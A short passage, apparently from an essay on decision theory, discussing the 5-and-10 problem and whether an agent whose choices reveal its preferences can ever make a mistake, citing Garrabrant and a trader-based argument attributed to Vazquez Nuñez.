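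If every choice reveals what the agent prefers at that moment, no choice can be a mistake. This is a problem for a defender who says that taking the ten changed the agent's preferences. Vazquez Nuñez offers the partial answer that if a bias made the agent's predictions go wrong, some wealthy trader would keep pushing the agent towards the ten and might eventually prevail. This would allow for mistakes that surprise the agent, but Garrabrant's agent is never surprised, because it expects to take the five and receive 0.5, and does. On this account it makes no mistake, even though taking the ten once to explore would show that its belief about the ten was false.
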